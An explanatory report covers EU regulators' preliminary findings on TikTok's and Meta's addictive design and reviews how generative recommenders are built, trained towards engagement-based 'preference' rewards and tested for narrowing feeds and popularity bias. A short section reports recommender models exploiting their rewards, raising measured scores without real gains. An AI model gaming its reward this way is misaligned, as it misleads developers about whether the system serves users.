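|---|---|---|
| February, TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations | Infinite scroll disabled over time, effective screen-time breaks, a modified recommender |
| July, Instagram and Facebook | The same four features | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective breaks, a recommender less focused on engagement |
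| November, TikTok | Repeated recommendation of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image | More weight on explicit preferences, no reliance on viewing time, more accessible controls |

All three findings are provisional. The companies can respond before the Commission decides, and a confirmed breach could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual worldwide revenue. TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) and the November one "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

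For the February case, European Commission officials drew on TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, a review of published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission criticises TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. At the press briefing, a spokesman said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok. Such figures show heavy use, which is not necessarily compulsive.

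The November case is closer to an audit. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials told reporters they had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, arguing that such videos can look harmless individually but do damage through repetition. In their tests, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, the "not interested" button stopped working after a while, and TikTok's own methods for varying the feed were ineffective. If these tests were sound, they are good evidence that some users' feeds narrow and stay narrow. They don't measure how the videos affect viewers, so the Commission has to rely on its experts and other people's research for that.

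Outsiders have had trouble checking the evidence. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, and a month after the February announcement it had still not published the full findings, according to Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for legal scholars. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the case against Meta has a "contestable legal basis" and is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. A final decision against the platforms would establish only that they had handled a risk badly, since a company could break this law without anyone having measured a harm. A company that had assessed the risk and responded reasonably could also comply while some harm remained.

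Officials want TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want, but the evidence does not fully support this remedy. Milli and colleagues' simulation suggests that it can make a feed less angry. However, Cunningham and colleagues found that few people use such controls, so a feed that ignored viewing time would have little information about most of its users. Some teenagers with depression would also ask for videos about sadness, so choosing between stated and revealed preferences does not settle what a good feed for them would contain.

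The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials told Martin that this rule came directly from the TikTok investigation. Because the rule bans only sole reliance on these signals, a platform might comply by adding a survey answer with a tiny weight, which would change almost nothing in its recommendations. The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. As of 12 November, Parliament and the Council had yet to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

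TikTok may already have better evidence on rabbit holes than the Commission does. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users as a control group, without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death cannot show whether the changes would have protected him, but if TikTok assigned the group at random, comparing it with the other 90% would show how much the changes shortened such streams, and perhaps whether they affected late-night use or searches about self-harm. Moehring and colleagues want independent auditors to check such long-running comparisons. In August, US senators demanded answers from TikTok about Nasca's death.

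## How generative recommenders are built and what they are trained to prefer

Most systems in the studies so far score candidates one at a time by predicted engagement. Since 2023, companies have also built generative recommenders in the strict sense, which generate a code that identifies the next item, much as a language model generates the next word. Developers often add a training stage called preference alignment. The name suggests that this stage might correct what engagement ranking gets wrong, and the companies' technical papers describe the training rewards in enough detail to check whether it does.

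### Turning an item into a short code

A conventional recommender labels each item with an arbitrary number, called an atomic identifier. It learns an embedding for each item from people's clicks. An embedding is a list of numbers that places items with similar audiences close together. To find candidates, the recommender computes an embedding for the user and searches for the items nearest to it. On a large platform, embeddings take up nearly the whole model. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a conventional YouTube model in which the neural network accounts for 0.4% of the parameters. Another limitation is that a new item has no clicks from which to learn its embedding.

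Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*, proposed semantic IDs, which come from an item's content. They tested their system, TIGER, on products from Amazon. A language model turned each product's title, price, brand and category into 768 numbers, and a second network compressed these to 32. A method called residual quantisation then converted the 32 numbers into codes:

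1. Compare the item's numbers with the 256 reference points in a first "codebook", and write down which point is nearest.
2. Subtract that point. What is left is the residual.
3. Do the same to the residual with a second codebook, and to what then remains with a third.

If each item were described by two numbers instead of 32, one item might lie at (6.3, 2.8). If the nearest point in the first codebook is number 7, at (6, 2), subtracting it leaves a residual of (0.3, 0.8). The point nearest to that residual in the second codebook might be number 1, at (0.5, 0.5), which leaves (−0.2, 0.3). The nearest point in the third codebook might then be number 4, at (−0.2, 0.2). The item's semantic ID is therefore (7, 1, 4), and the three points add up to (6.3, 2.7), close to the item's original position.

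Three codes with 256 values each allow about 16.8 million (256³) sequences, but the model needs only 768 symbols to represent them. Two similar products can still get the same three codes, so TIGER adds a fourth to tell them apart. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses three codes with 8,192 values each, which allow about 550 billion sequences.

The first code describes an item roughly and later codes add detail. In one demonstration by Rajput and colleagues, a single value of the first code covered most hair products. Because similar items share their first codes, a click on one also informs the model's predictions about the others, including new ones. This sharing improves the predictions. With semantic IDs, the correct next beauty product was among the model's top five predictions 4.5% of the time, compared with 3.0% when the researchers assigned codes at random.

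YouTube and Kuaishou also use viewing behaviour to make the codes, so videos often watched by the same people get similar ones. This improves predictions, but it could also give body-positivity and weight-loss videos similar codes, building in the confusion between them that Solheim and Wang describe.

### Generating a recommendation

Developers put each user's past items in order, replace every item with its codes and train a transformer to predict the next code. The probability of an item is the product of the probabilities of its codes. If the model gives the first code a probability of 0.5, the second 0.4 and the third 0.9, the item has a probability of 0.18.

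The system usually produces several candidates with a beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial sequences after each code. This can reduce variety. For example, if the model gives cycling a probability of 0.6 and cooking 0.4, and each topic splits evenly between two second codes, the four partial sequences have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. A search that keeps two of them drops cooking. Real systems keep many more (Kuaishou keeps 512), so they lose less variety, but YouTube's team found that beam search gave better but less diverse recommendations than random decoding.

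Operators can adjust how varied the recommendations are. Rajput and colleagues sampled codes in proportion to their probabilities. When they made those probabilities more even, the categories of the top ten products became more varied, and the entropy of those categories rose from 0.76 to 1.38.

Finally, a lookup table converts the codes back into items. Some generated sequences match no item in the catalogue, and the system has to discard them. These invalid sequences made up 0.1% to 1.6% of TIGER's top-ten lists and under 5% of YouTube's output.

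### Who uses them

YouTube had put its system, PLUM, into production by October 2025. It starts from Google's Gemini language model and generates candidates for both long videos and Shorts, which other models then rank. Kuaishou went further with *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to replace the separate stages of finding and ranking candidates with one generative model. According to Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), a redesigned version handled about a quarter of requests in the company's two main apps and all requests in its local-services section. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that the company's app in Brazil gets 57% of what it shows from generated candidates, though it still ranks them afterwards. *GenRec* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the generative system that the Chinese online shop JD uses on its homepage.

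Netflix has a different system, also called GenRec. *GenRec* (2026) explains that Netflix adapted a language model to score a large set of candidates in one pass, because generating codes one after another was too slow and expensive. The paper also mentions a Spotify system that uses semantic IDs to recommend podcasts.

Other well-known "generative" systems do not generate item codes either. Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues at Meta introduced HSTU in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024). It treats a user's history as one long sequence of items and actions, and uses a modified attention mechanism to process long histories faster. For ranking, it predicts what the user would do with each candidate. Meta reported improvements of up to 12.4% in its online tests. X's published ranking model also scores candidates. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) reports that Google, Kuaishou and Meta also feed semantic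 IDs into conventional ranking models, so these IDs do not reliably indicate a generative recommender.

### Training on preferred and rejected lists

A model trained only to predict the next item imitates what people did with the items an older recommender showed them. Preference alignment is meant to take it beyond that. Deng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, a method from language models that learns from pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. For a preferred list W and a rejected list L, the loss is:

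*loss = −log σ( β log [new(W) / old(W)] − β log [new(L) / old(L)] )*

new(W) is the probability that the model being trained gives to list W, given the user's history, and old(W) is the probability it gave before this round of training. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the two ratios count. Training reduces the loss by making the preferred list more probable than the rejected one, relative to their starting probabilities.

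With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 before the model changes. If the model doubles the probability of W and halves that of L, the expression in brackets is log 4, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. If it does the opposite, the loss rises to 1.61.

The reason for preferring W comes from outside this formula. Developers of language models often ask people to compare two answers, but a recommender's user sees only one list per request. Deng and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on past behaviour to predict how a user would respond to a list. For 1% of training examples, the recommender generated 128 lists of five videos. The list with the highest predicted reward became W and the one with the lowest became L, so the user did not compare the two lists and may not have seen either.

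In a test on 1% of Kuaishou's main traffic, the generative model increased total watch time by 1.21% over the existing recommender, and by 1.68% after preference alignment. Deng and colleagues also report large improvements in offline tests, but these are weaker evidence because the reward model that chose the training pairs also scored the results.

### Learning from groups of candidates

The *OneRec Technical Report* replaces pairs with whole groups. For each user in a 1% sample, the system generates 512 videos and a reward model scores them. The training method, a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each video with the rest of its group:

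*advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation*

Four videos with rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 have advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the model more likely to recommend the fourth video and less likely to recommend the first. If all four rewards were a tenth as large, the advantages would be the same, so the method promotes the highest-reward video in a group even when the user would probably enjoy none of them.

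As this training lowered the probability of low-scoring videos, it also lowered the probability of many valid codes, until more than half of the generated sequences matched no video. Kuaishou's team then added a reward for valid codes, which raised the valid share to 95% and increased watch time by 0.30%.

Training on pairs of outputs can give different results from training on groups. In tests on Kuaishou's live streams, *OneLive* (2026) found that group-based training helped regardless of how many sequences the beam search kept, while direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs, helped only when the search kept many.

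JD's version also trains on groups of candidates, with three additions. A candidate gets no reward unless it passes a relevance check. Products the user clicked on or ordered get the highest reward in their group, in case the reward model scores them too low. An extra loss term trains the model to keep predicting those clicks and orders, which keeps it close to real user behaviour.

### Live feedback, corrected for video length

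The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that needs less computing power and also learns from users' reactions to videos they have been shown. The main signal is play time. Raw play time would favour long videos, so the system compares each play time with the same user's earlier ones for videos of similar length.

Suppose someone watches 20 seconds of a half-minute clip and 60 seconds of a ten-minute video. Their last five play times for short clips were 5, 8, 12, 18 and 30 seconds, so 20 seconds matches or beats four of the five and scores 0.8. Their last five for videos of about ten minutes were 40, 90, 200, 400 and 600 seconds, so 60 seconds matches or beats only one and scores 0.2. The short clip therefore counts as the better recommendation, although the user spent less time on it.

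Videos scoring in the top quarter of a training batch get an advantage of +1. Those with explicit negative feedback, such as a click on "dislike", get −1, and the system ignores the rest. The correction removes a bias towards long videos, but it doesn't distinguish enjoyment from what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. A clip that someone wishes they had skipped still counts as a success if they watched an unusually large amount of it and didn't press "dislike".

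Learning from live reactions also creates the kind of feedback loop that Jiang and colleagues describe, because the model's recommendations produce some of its next training data. Kuaishou's team presents this as an advantage. When they trained V2's reward only on reactions to the older recommender's videos, watch time rose but comments fell by about 5%. When they added reactions to OneRec's own recommendations, comments rose by 5% to 6%. The tests did not show whether users' tastes had changed or the model had learned more about the tastes they already had.

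### What the companies' tests found

Kuaishou tested both versions for a week on 5% of traffic in its main app and Kuaishou Lite. Stay time is the total time people spend in the app.

| Version and baseline | App | Stay time | Watch time | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneRec, generation only, against the old system | Kuaishou | +0.01% | +0.07% | −2.00% |
| | Lite | +0.06% | +0.05% | −2.64% |
| OneRec with reward-model selection, against the old system | Kuaishou | +0.54% | +1.98% | +2.43% |
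| | Lite | +1.24% | +3.28% | +1.49% |
| OneRec-V2, against OneRec | Kuaishou | +0.467% | +1.367% | +3.924% |
| | Lite | +0.741% | +0.762% | +5.393% |

The generative model alone, even after preference alignment, only matched the old system on time spent and received fewer likes. The gains appeared when a reward model scored the generated candidates and selected among them. That step closely resembles conventional ranking, so the test does not show that generating codes caused the gains. Generating codes did cut operating costs to 10.6% of those of the old pipeline.

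For someone who spends an hour a day in the app, 0.54% is about 19 seconds and 1.24% is about 45 seconds. Such small effects are detectable because the tests are very large. *PROMISE* (2026) describes a later Kuaishou experiment that compared groups of about 20 million users and found a 0.121% rise in total app time, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.20%. But a precise estimate for one week gives little evidence of whether people will be glad of the extra time or still be using the app a year later.

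JD tested each version on 10% of traffic for a month. Before preference alignment, the generative model increased clicks by 8.5% and purchases by 7.3% over the existing system. Alignment raised these gains to 9.5% and 8.7%. YouTube tested PLUM by adding its candidate videos to the existing pool. Compared with adding an equal number from YouTube's best conventional model, this increased views by 0.80% for long videos and 0.39% for Shorts, and a measure of satisfaction by 0.06% and 0.39% respectively.

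### Whose preferences?

The papers use "preference" for quite different mixtures of signals:

| System | What raises the reward | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| First OneRec | Predicted watch time, views, follows and likes for a list | None |
| Redesigned OneRec | Predicted clicks, views, long views, likes and other actions | Valid codes; a penalty for too much viral content |
| OneRec-V2 | Recorded play time, relative to similar videos | Explicit negative feedback, such as "dislike" |
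| JD's GenRec | A model's preference score; recorded clicks and orders | A relevance check |
| YouTube's PLUM | Clicks, weighted using engagement and satisfaction signals | None reported |

The redesigned OneRec calls its reward a "preference score". Kuaishou's team introduced it because a hand-tuned weighted sum of predicted actions is hard to get right and does not adapt to individual users. A neural network produces the new score, but the company still chooses a weight for each action. In training, the network compares its single score with a record of whether each action happened, and the weights determine how much each mismatch counts. A little calculus gives the score that minimises this loss for a particular user and video:

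*score = sum of (weight × probability of the action) / sum of the weights*

For example, if a view has a weight of 1 and a probability of 0.6, and a like has a weight of 3 and a probability of 0.1, the best score is (0.6 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.225. This is the engagement-ranking formula divided by a constant. A real network only approximates this score, and can do so more accurately for some users than others. But the "preference" training still targets a weighted sum of predicted engagement, as in a conventional feed.

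In Kuaishou's systems, then, "preference" largely means engagement, though V2 uses recorded rather than predicted engagement. The main exception is the "dislike" button, which lets users object directly. Few people use such controls, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so the button probably affects only a small share of recommendations. JD's orders are more deliberate than clicks, but people also regret purchases, and the reward does not account for returns.

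YouTube's PLUM is the most likely of the five systems to learn from what viewers say. In their paper on PLUM, He and colleagues do not define its satisfaction signals, but these may include the viewer ratings that Cristos Goodrow, a co-author, described in 2021. If so, PLUM learns partly from stated preferences. The Kuaishou and JD papers mention no survey answers in their rewards, and none of the five systems' rewards, as described, includes a measure of wellbeing or of the variety each user sees. Similarly, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed a broader range of generative techniques in *Multi-Objective Recommendation in the Era of Generative AI* and found that most research aimed at accuracy and neglected goals such as diversity and fairness.

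This is the companies' choice, since the training methods would work with other rewards. A company could ask a sample of users which of two lists they preferred, train a reward model on the answers and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Kuaishou's own comparison shows how much the reward matters. The team trained one version of V2's new design with the older reward model and another on live play time. In the main app, both increased stay time by about 0.3% over the first OneRec design, but comments rose by 15.5% with the reward model and 0.9% with play time.

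Kuaishou's later work still pursues commercial goals. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* trains separate parts of the model to find videos that people will watch for longer or share, and reports a 0.37% increase in usage time. *HGenPush* (2026) applies generative recommendation to push notifications, and reports 1.577% more clicks per notification and 0.148% more time in the app. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) evaluates a system for local services by revenue and the number of recommendations shown. The companies also measure whether people return, and OneRec's reward-model selection raised a seven-day retention measure by 0.05% and 0.08%. People are presumably less likely to return to an app that gives them nothing, but compulsive users also return.

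### When the model exploits its reward

Reward hacking happens when training raises the measured reward without improving what the developers wanted. The *OneRec Technical Report* gives a mild example. When the model learned from its own latest output instead of an earlier version's, the predicted chance that users would view its videos rose by 5.6%, but stay time hardly changed (a gain of 1.56% over the old system instead of 1.51%). The team attributes this to "slight reward hacking" caused by a poorly defined reward.

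When the team in that experiment rewarded only predicted viewing, stay time rose, but people watched about 14% fewer videos than with the old system. This could mean either that they were enjoying longer videos or that they were finding less they liked. Rewarding the broader preference score increased both stay time and the number of videos watched.

Without extra filtering, OneRec showed significantly more videos from accounts that recycle other people's clips, because the reward did not reflect what the company disliked about them. The team reduced the reward for these videos once their share passed a chosen limit. Exposure to the videos fell by 9.59%, while watch time and stay time remained stable. Facebook had a similar experience when it stopped counting angry reactions. In both cases, engagement signals had favoured material that the company did not need.

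Zou and colleagues show that a relevance check can help a model predict what users will choose. After group-based training without the check, JD's model received slightly higher rewards and generated fewer invalid codes. But its top 50 suggestions included the product the user chose next 70.2% of the time, down from 71.9%. With the check, the figure rose to 74.4%.

Kuaishou's team argues that using real feedback in V2 reduces the problem because there is no reward model whose mistakes the recommender could exploit. This addresses wrong predictions of play time, but play time may still be the wrong goal. The team also says that V2's design links short-term watching to long-term satisfaction, although its tests measured only a week of app use.

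### New videos and the range of what people see

Rajput et al. expected semantic IDs to help new items and make recommenders less prone to feedback loops. Results from deployed systems are mixed. He et al. compared PLUM with a conventional model by counting how many different videos made up 95% of what each showed. PLUM's count was 2.6 times as high for long videos and 13 times as high for Shorts. At JD, less popular products appeared 10% more often and received 16% more clicks.

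The most worrying figures come from Kuaishou. In the main test of V2, only about a quarter of the test group's requests reached the generative model. In a separate test where all requests did, likes rose by 15% in the main app and 13% in Lite, but views of new videos fell by 44.7% and 36.7%. Cluster density rose by 11.7% and 7.9%. The V2 report does not define this measure, but it presumably reflects how much recommendations bunch into groups of similar videos. The team calls these trends concerning.

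This may result from how Kuaishou used the model, not from semantic IDs themselves. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* reserved places among the candidates for a part of the model trained to find new videos, and its measure of new-video distribution rose by 2.09%. However, all these figures are totals for a platform or a test group. YouTube could show a wider range of videos overall while each viewer saw a narrower one, but researchers have so far explored this possibility mainly in simulations.

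## Simulations and offline tests of narrowing in generative recommenders

Researchers have used simulations to study whether one person's feed narrows as a generative recommender keeps learning from reactions to its own recommendations. Others have trained models on old purchase records and counted which items the models recommend.

### RecLoop: fifteen rounds with simulated shoppers

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative and two conventional recommenders in a simulation called RecLoop. One generative model was TIGER, the research system that introduced semantic IDs. The other was an open-source version of OneRec that shares the basic design of Kuaishou's system but not its data or preference alignment. The conventional models, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, process a user's past purchases in order and score every product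 as a possible next choice.

The simulated shoppers are based on Amazon reviewers, 4,905 for office products and 19,412 for toys and games. A language model writes a profile of each person from their real history and then acts as that person. In every round, the recommender shows each shopper five products, the shopper must pick one, and the recommender retrains on data that includes the new picks. Every five rounds, the language model revises the profiles to reflect the choices so far.

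Yang and colleagues tracked several measures over 15 rounds:

- *Category entropy* is the measure of variety from the Spotify experiment, applied to the product categories in each user's list of five. A fall means that individual feeds are narrowing.
- *Overlap between users* is the number of products two lists share, divided by the number of different products on the two lists together. Two lists of five with one product in common score 1/9, or 0.11. A rise means homogenisation.
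- *Coverage* is the share of the catalogue that the system shows to at least one user.
- The *Gini coefficient* measures how unequally products share the exposure. It is 0 if all products appear equally often and close to 1 if a few take nearly everything.
- *Code entropy*, which applies only to generative models, measures how evenly recommendations spread over the possible codes at each position of the semantic ID.

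Category entropy fell in most cases, and it fell fastest for the conventional models. The clearest exception was OneRec on toys, where entropy over the finest categories stayed at about one and a half times its first-round value. Overlap between users in the last round also favoured the generative models on office products, but not consistently on toys:

| Overlap after 15 rounds | Office products | Toys and games |
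|---|---|---|
| SASRec (conventional) | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec (conventional) | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 |

On office products, two SASRec users ended up sharing nearly two of their five products on average, compared with about 0.6 for two OneRec users. On toys, generative models had both the highest and the lowest final overlap between users. OneRec's overlap started at about 0.048, jumped to 0.103 in the fourth round and then fell back, so its high final figure mostly reflects its starting level.

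The generative models compare less favourably on the Gini coefficient. It generally rose for all four models, and on toys it ended at 0.970 for TIGER and 0.916 for OneRec, compared with 0.907 for SASRec and 0.760 for Mamba4Rec. Both generative models had been above 0.9 from the start. On office products, all four ended between 0.966 and 0.993, with OneRec the lowest.

On toys, TIGER had both the lowest overlap and the most unequal exposure. The two can occur together because a system can show users different products from one another while recommending almost none of the catalogue. Suppose a recommender used only 358 of the 11,924 toys and showed each equally often. Its Gini coefficient would be 0.97, yet two random lists of five would share only 0.07 products on average (25/358).

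Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are "generally less prone" to narrowing and homogenisation. The office products results support this conclusion, but the toys results support it only in part. Yang and colleagues also did not compare the accuracy of the four models. A recommender that chose products at random would do well on every one of these measures, so a model could look more diverse simply because it predicts users' preferences less accurately.

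### Why shared codes matter

Products with similar semantic IDs begin with the same code, so a small change in the model can affect many products at once. Suppose the model gives a first code a probability of 0.25, and a toy's second and third codes then have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. The toy's overall probability is 0.05. If feedback raises the first code's probability to 0.5 and the later probabilities stay the same, the toy's probability doubles to 0.10, as does the probability of every other item under that code relative to its own starting value. The other first codes now share a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.75, so if they shrink in proportion, their items become a third less likely.

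The mix of items under the favoured code has not changed, so the narrowing appears only at the first position. With four first codes, each starting at a probability of 0.25, entropy at that position would fall from 2 bits to about 1.8.

RecLoop produced this pattern most clearly with TIGER on office products. Over the 15 rounds, entropy fell by 54% at the first code, 40% at the second and 13% at the third. The ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last. OneRec's entropy fell more evenly, by 18%, 19% and 13%. However, codes may not match categories that a person would recognise, so a fall in code entropy matters to users only if they also see a narrower range of products.

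How developers make the codes can change the result. Yang and colleagues built one set from product descriptions and another from purchasing behaviour, so that products bought by the same people had similar codes. With TIGER on office products, far fewer distinct code sequences were still in use at the end with the behavioural codes than with the description-based ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that popular products had received similar behavioural codes, which gave the loop a more concentrated starting point. But the choice of codes made little difference to OneRec on office products, and on toys OneRec lost less variety at the finer levels with behavioural codes. YouTube and Kuaishou also use behavioural codes, but these results do not show whether those codes narrow their feeds.

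Larger models kept more codes in use. On toys, a version of OneRec with 3 billion parameters still used 129 of 256 possible first codes in the last round, compared with 63 for a version with half a billion. For third codes, the figures were 233 and 70. The differences were smaller on office products.

This finding complicates the main comparison. Yang and colleagues trained all four models to predict the next purchase, so that any difference in variety would come from the architecture. But OneRec also starts from a language model with at least half a billion parameters, already trained on a large amount of text. Its size and earlier training could explain some of the variety that the researchers attribute to generating codes.

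### Popular products and niche ones

Other researchers have examined generative recommenders at a single point in time and found that they recommend mostly popular items. *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on Amazon data. The most popular 20% of products, which the paper calls "head" items, filled more than 97% of the recommendation lists. One model, LC-Rec, recommended head items 24,212 times and all other items 560 times.

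Popular products also make up a large share of what people buy, so the 97% is not all bias. Yin and colleagues argue that the model exaggerates this imbalance in two ways. First, training on a purchase raises the probability of that product's codes and lowers that of the alternatives. The codes of niche products are seldom the right answer, so training mostly lowers their probability. Second, generating codes in sequence multiplies the error. If a model overweights the popular alternative by a factor of 1.5 at each of three codes, it overweights the popular product by a factor of about 3.4 overall.

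*Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking* (2026) also reports that the bias grows at each step and is stronger at the second code than at the first. But RecLoop's largest losses of variety with TIGER were at the first code. Both results can be right because RecLoop measured how a model's output changed over repeated rounds, while the other study measured how much a trained model exaggerates the popularity already in its data.

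A different way of assigning codes can greatly reduce the problem. Yin and colleagues gave each niche product the codes of the most similar popular product, followed by extra codes of its own, so that the two compete at only one step. They also penalised the model for generating popular products in place of similar niche ones. Their system recommended popular products 15,372 times and other products 9,400 times. On musical instruments, the share of users whose next purchase was among the top ten recommendations was 10.2%, compared with 10.5% for LC-Rec, but for niche purchases it rose from 0.4% to 1.7%.

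None of this shows that generative recommenders favour popular items more than conventional ones do. Yi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation*, compare the two on four datasets, including one from 1688, a Chinese wholesale site. They divide popular items' share of exposure by those items' share of users' choices, do the same for niche items, and divide the first result by the second. If popular items get 90% of the exposure and 60% of the choices, while niche items get 10% and 40%, the ratio is 1.5/0.25, or 6. A ratio of 1 means that exposure matches demand. The table shows the distance from 1, so this example would score 5.

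| Distance from proportional exposure | 1688 | Beauty | Pet supplies | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (conventional) | 0.86 | 13.2 | 45.5 | 5.2 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.74 | 21.9 | 25.3 | 6.9 |
| Yi and colleagues' generative model, supervised training only | 0.65 | 13.2 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 0.76 | 15.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| The same model after standard distillation | 0.72 | 16.1 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
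| The same model after the team's own method, HERO | 0.39 | 12.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

TIGER was closer to proportional exposure than SASRec on two datasets and further from it on the other two. The differences between datasets were much larger than any consistent difference between conventional and generative models.

*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested whether such biases build up over time. For each of five periods, the simulation replaced the items each person really consumed with the same number of the system's recommendations, then retrained the system. It did not use a language model to play the users. The systems tested used language models to write user profiles, invent extra training data or generate the recommendations. Over the five periods, their recommendations shifted further towards popular items.

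Park and colleagues also divided users into two groups according to how the system represented them. In the system that generated recommendations directly, the distance between the groups on film data grew from 3.73 to 9.29. LightGCN, a conventional recommender, showed much weaker separation or none. These distances are between representations inside a model, so they do not show that the two groups saw different films. The researchers defined the groups by their positions in the last period and then traced them backwards, which makes growing separation easier to find. They treated LightGCN the same way, however, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

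RecLoop and EchoTrace also interpret differences between users in opposite ways. Yang and colleagues treat lasting differences between users' lists as a good sign, because the lists have not become homogenised. Park and colleagues treat growing differences between groups of users as a sign of polarisation. A generative recommender that sent people into separate niches could therefore do well in RecLoop and badly in EchoTrace.

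### How preference alignment affects variety

RecLoop does not test "preference-aligned" recommenders. Yang and colleagues left out reinforcement learning to keep the models' training comparable, so their version of OneRec lacks the stage in which Kuaishou trains its model towards a reward. The evidence on this stage comes from offline tests, which compare a model's recommendations before and after that training but do not simulate a feedback loop.

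*SPRec* (2024) raised the concern early by analysing direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected items. With the usual settings, the method exaggerates differences in how often items appear as the preferred one. If developers draw the rejected items at random and set β in the loss formula to 0.5, an item that is preferred twice as often as another gets four times the boost.

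With reinforcement learning, the choice of reward matters a great deal. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, started with a language model that already generated semantic IDs for Amazon products. They trained it further with several different rewards and counted how many different products it ranked first for at least one user:

| Reward | Beauty products ranked first | Sports products ranked first |
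|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 840 |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 840 |
| Matching the user's next purchase | 1,659 | 788 |
| Score from a conventional recommender | 837 | 169 |
| The same score minus each product's average | 1,830 | 699 |
| Each product's average score only | 32 | 15 |

Only the conventional recommender's score caused a collapse in variety. On beauty products, accuracy hardly changed, so a company that checked only accuracy would have missed the collapse. When the conventional recommender ranked the beauty products itself, it put 3,407 different ones first, so it was not the source of the uniformity.

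Li and colleagues trace the collapse to the part of each score that is the same for everyone. Suppose product A scores 5 on average and product B scores 3, but one user's scores are 4.5 for A and 4 for B. A still earns the higher reward, although this user likes A less than most people do and B more. A model can therefore get good rewards by recommending A to nearly everybody. After subtracting the averages, A scores −0.5 and B scores 1, so recommending B to this user earns the higher reward.

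Kuaishou and JD also reward their models with scores from a model of user behaviour, so they could face the same problem. However, Li and colleagues used small models and product data, and the companies' rewards include other terms. Li and colleagues' count of first-ranked products also measures homogenisation across users rather than the range that any one user sees.

Rewarding a match with the next purchase caused no such collapse, but it defines preference narrowly. In *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 to the product the user bought next and 0 to every other product, including ones the user would have liked just as much. They add a further penalty for wrong answers to which the model assigned a high probability. When they sampled several recommendations for the same user, they often got the same product repeatedly,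 so they switched to beam search, which guarantees that the candidates in each training group are different.

A reward that accepts several good answers does not necessarily preserve variety either. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) studies GRPO, the group-based training method that Kuaishou adapted, on tasks other than recommendation. GRPO strengthens a correct answer each time the model produces it, so it strengthens more likely answers more often, and a small lead keeps growing. In a test with three equally correct answers, one came to dominate even when all three started equally likely. If a reward model gave three videos the same high score, the recommender might likewise settle on one of them.

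Yi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase or reduce popularity bias. Compared with supervised training alone, it moved exposure further from demand on 1688 and beauty products but closer to it on pet supplies and films. They also tested distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible code. They warn that a student can learn its teacher's bias towards popular items, then generate more of these items and so receive most of its further training on them. In their results, however, distillation had the same mixed effect as reinforcement learning.

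HERO, their own method, uses one teacher model for popular items and another for niche ones, and adds training on niche items that the student model rarely generates. It came closest to proportional exposure on all four datasets. In a 15-day live test on 1688, it raised the value of sales by 3.4% over the existing generative recommender (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 6.1%), and niche products got more exposure and more clicks per user. Reducing popularity bias can therefore increase sales, at least on a wholesale site.

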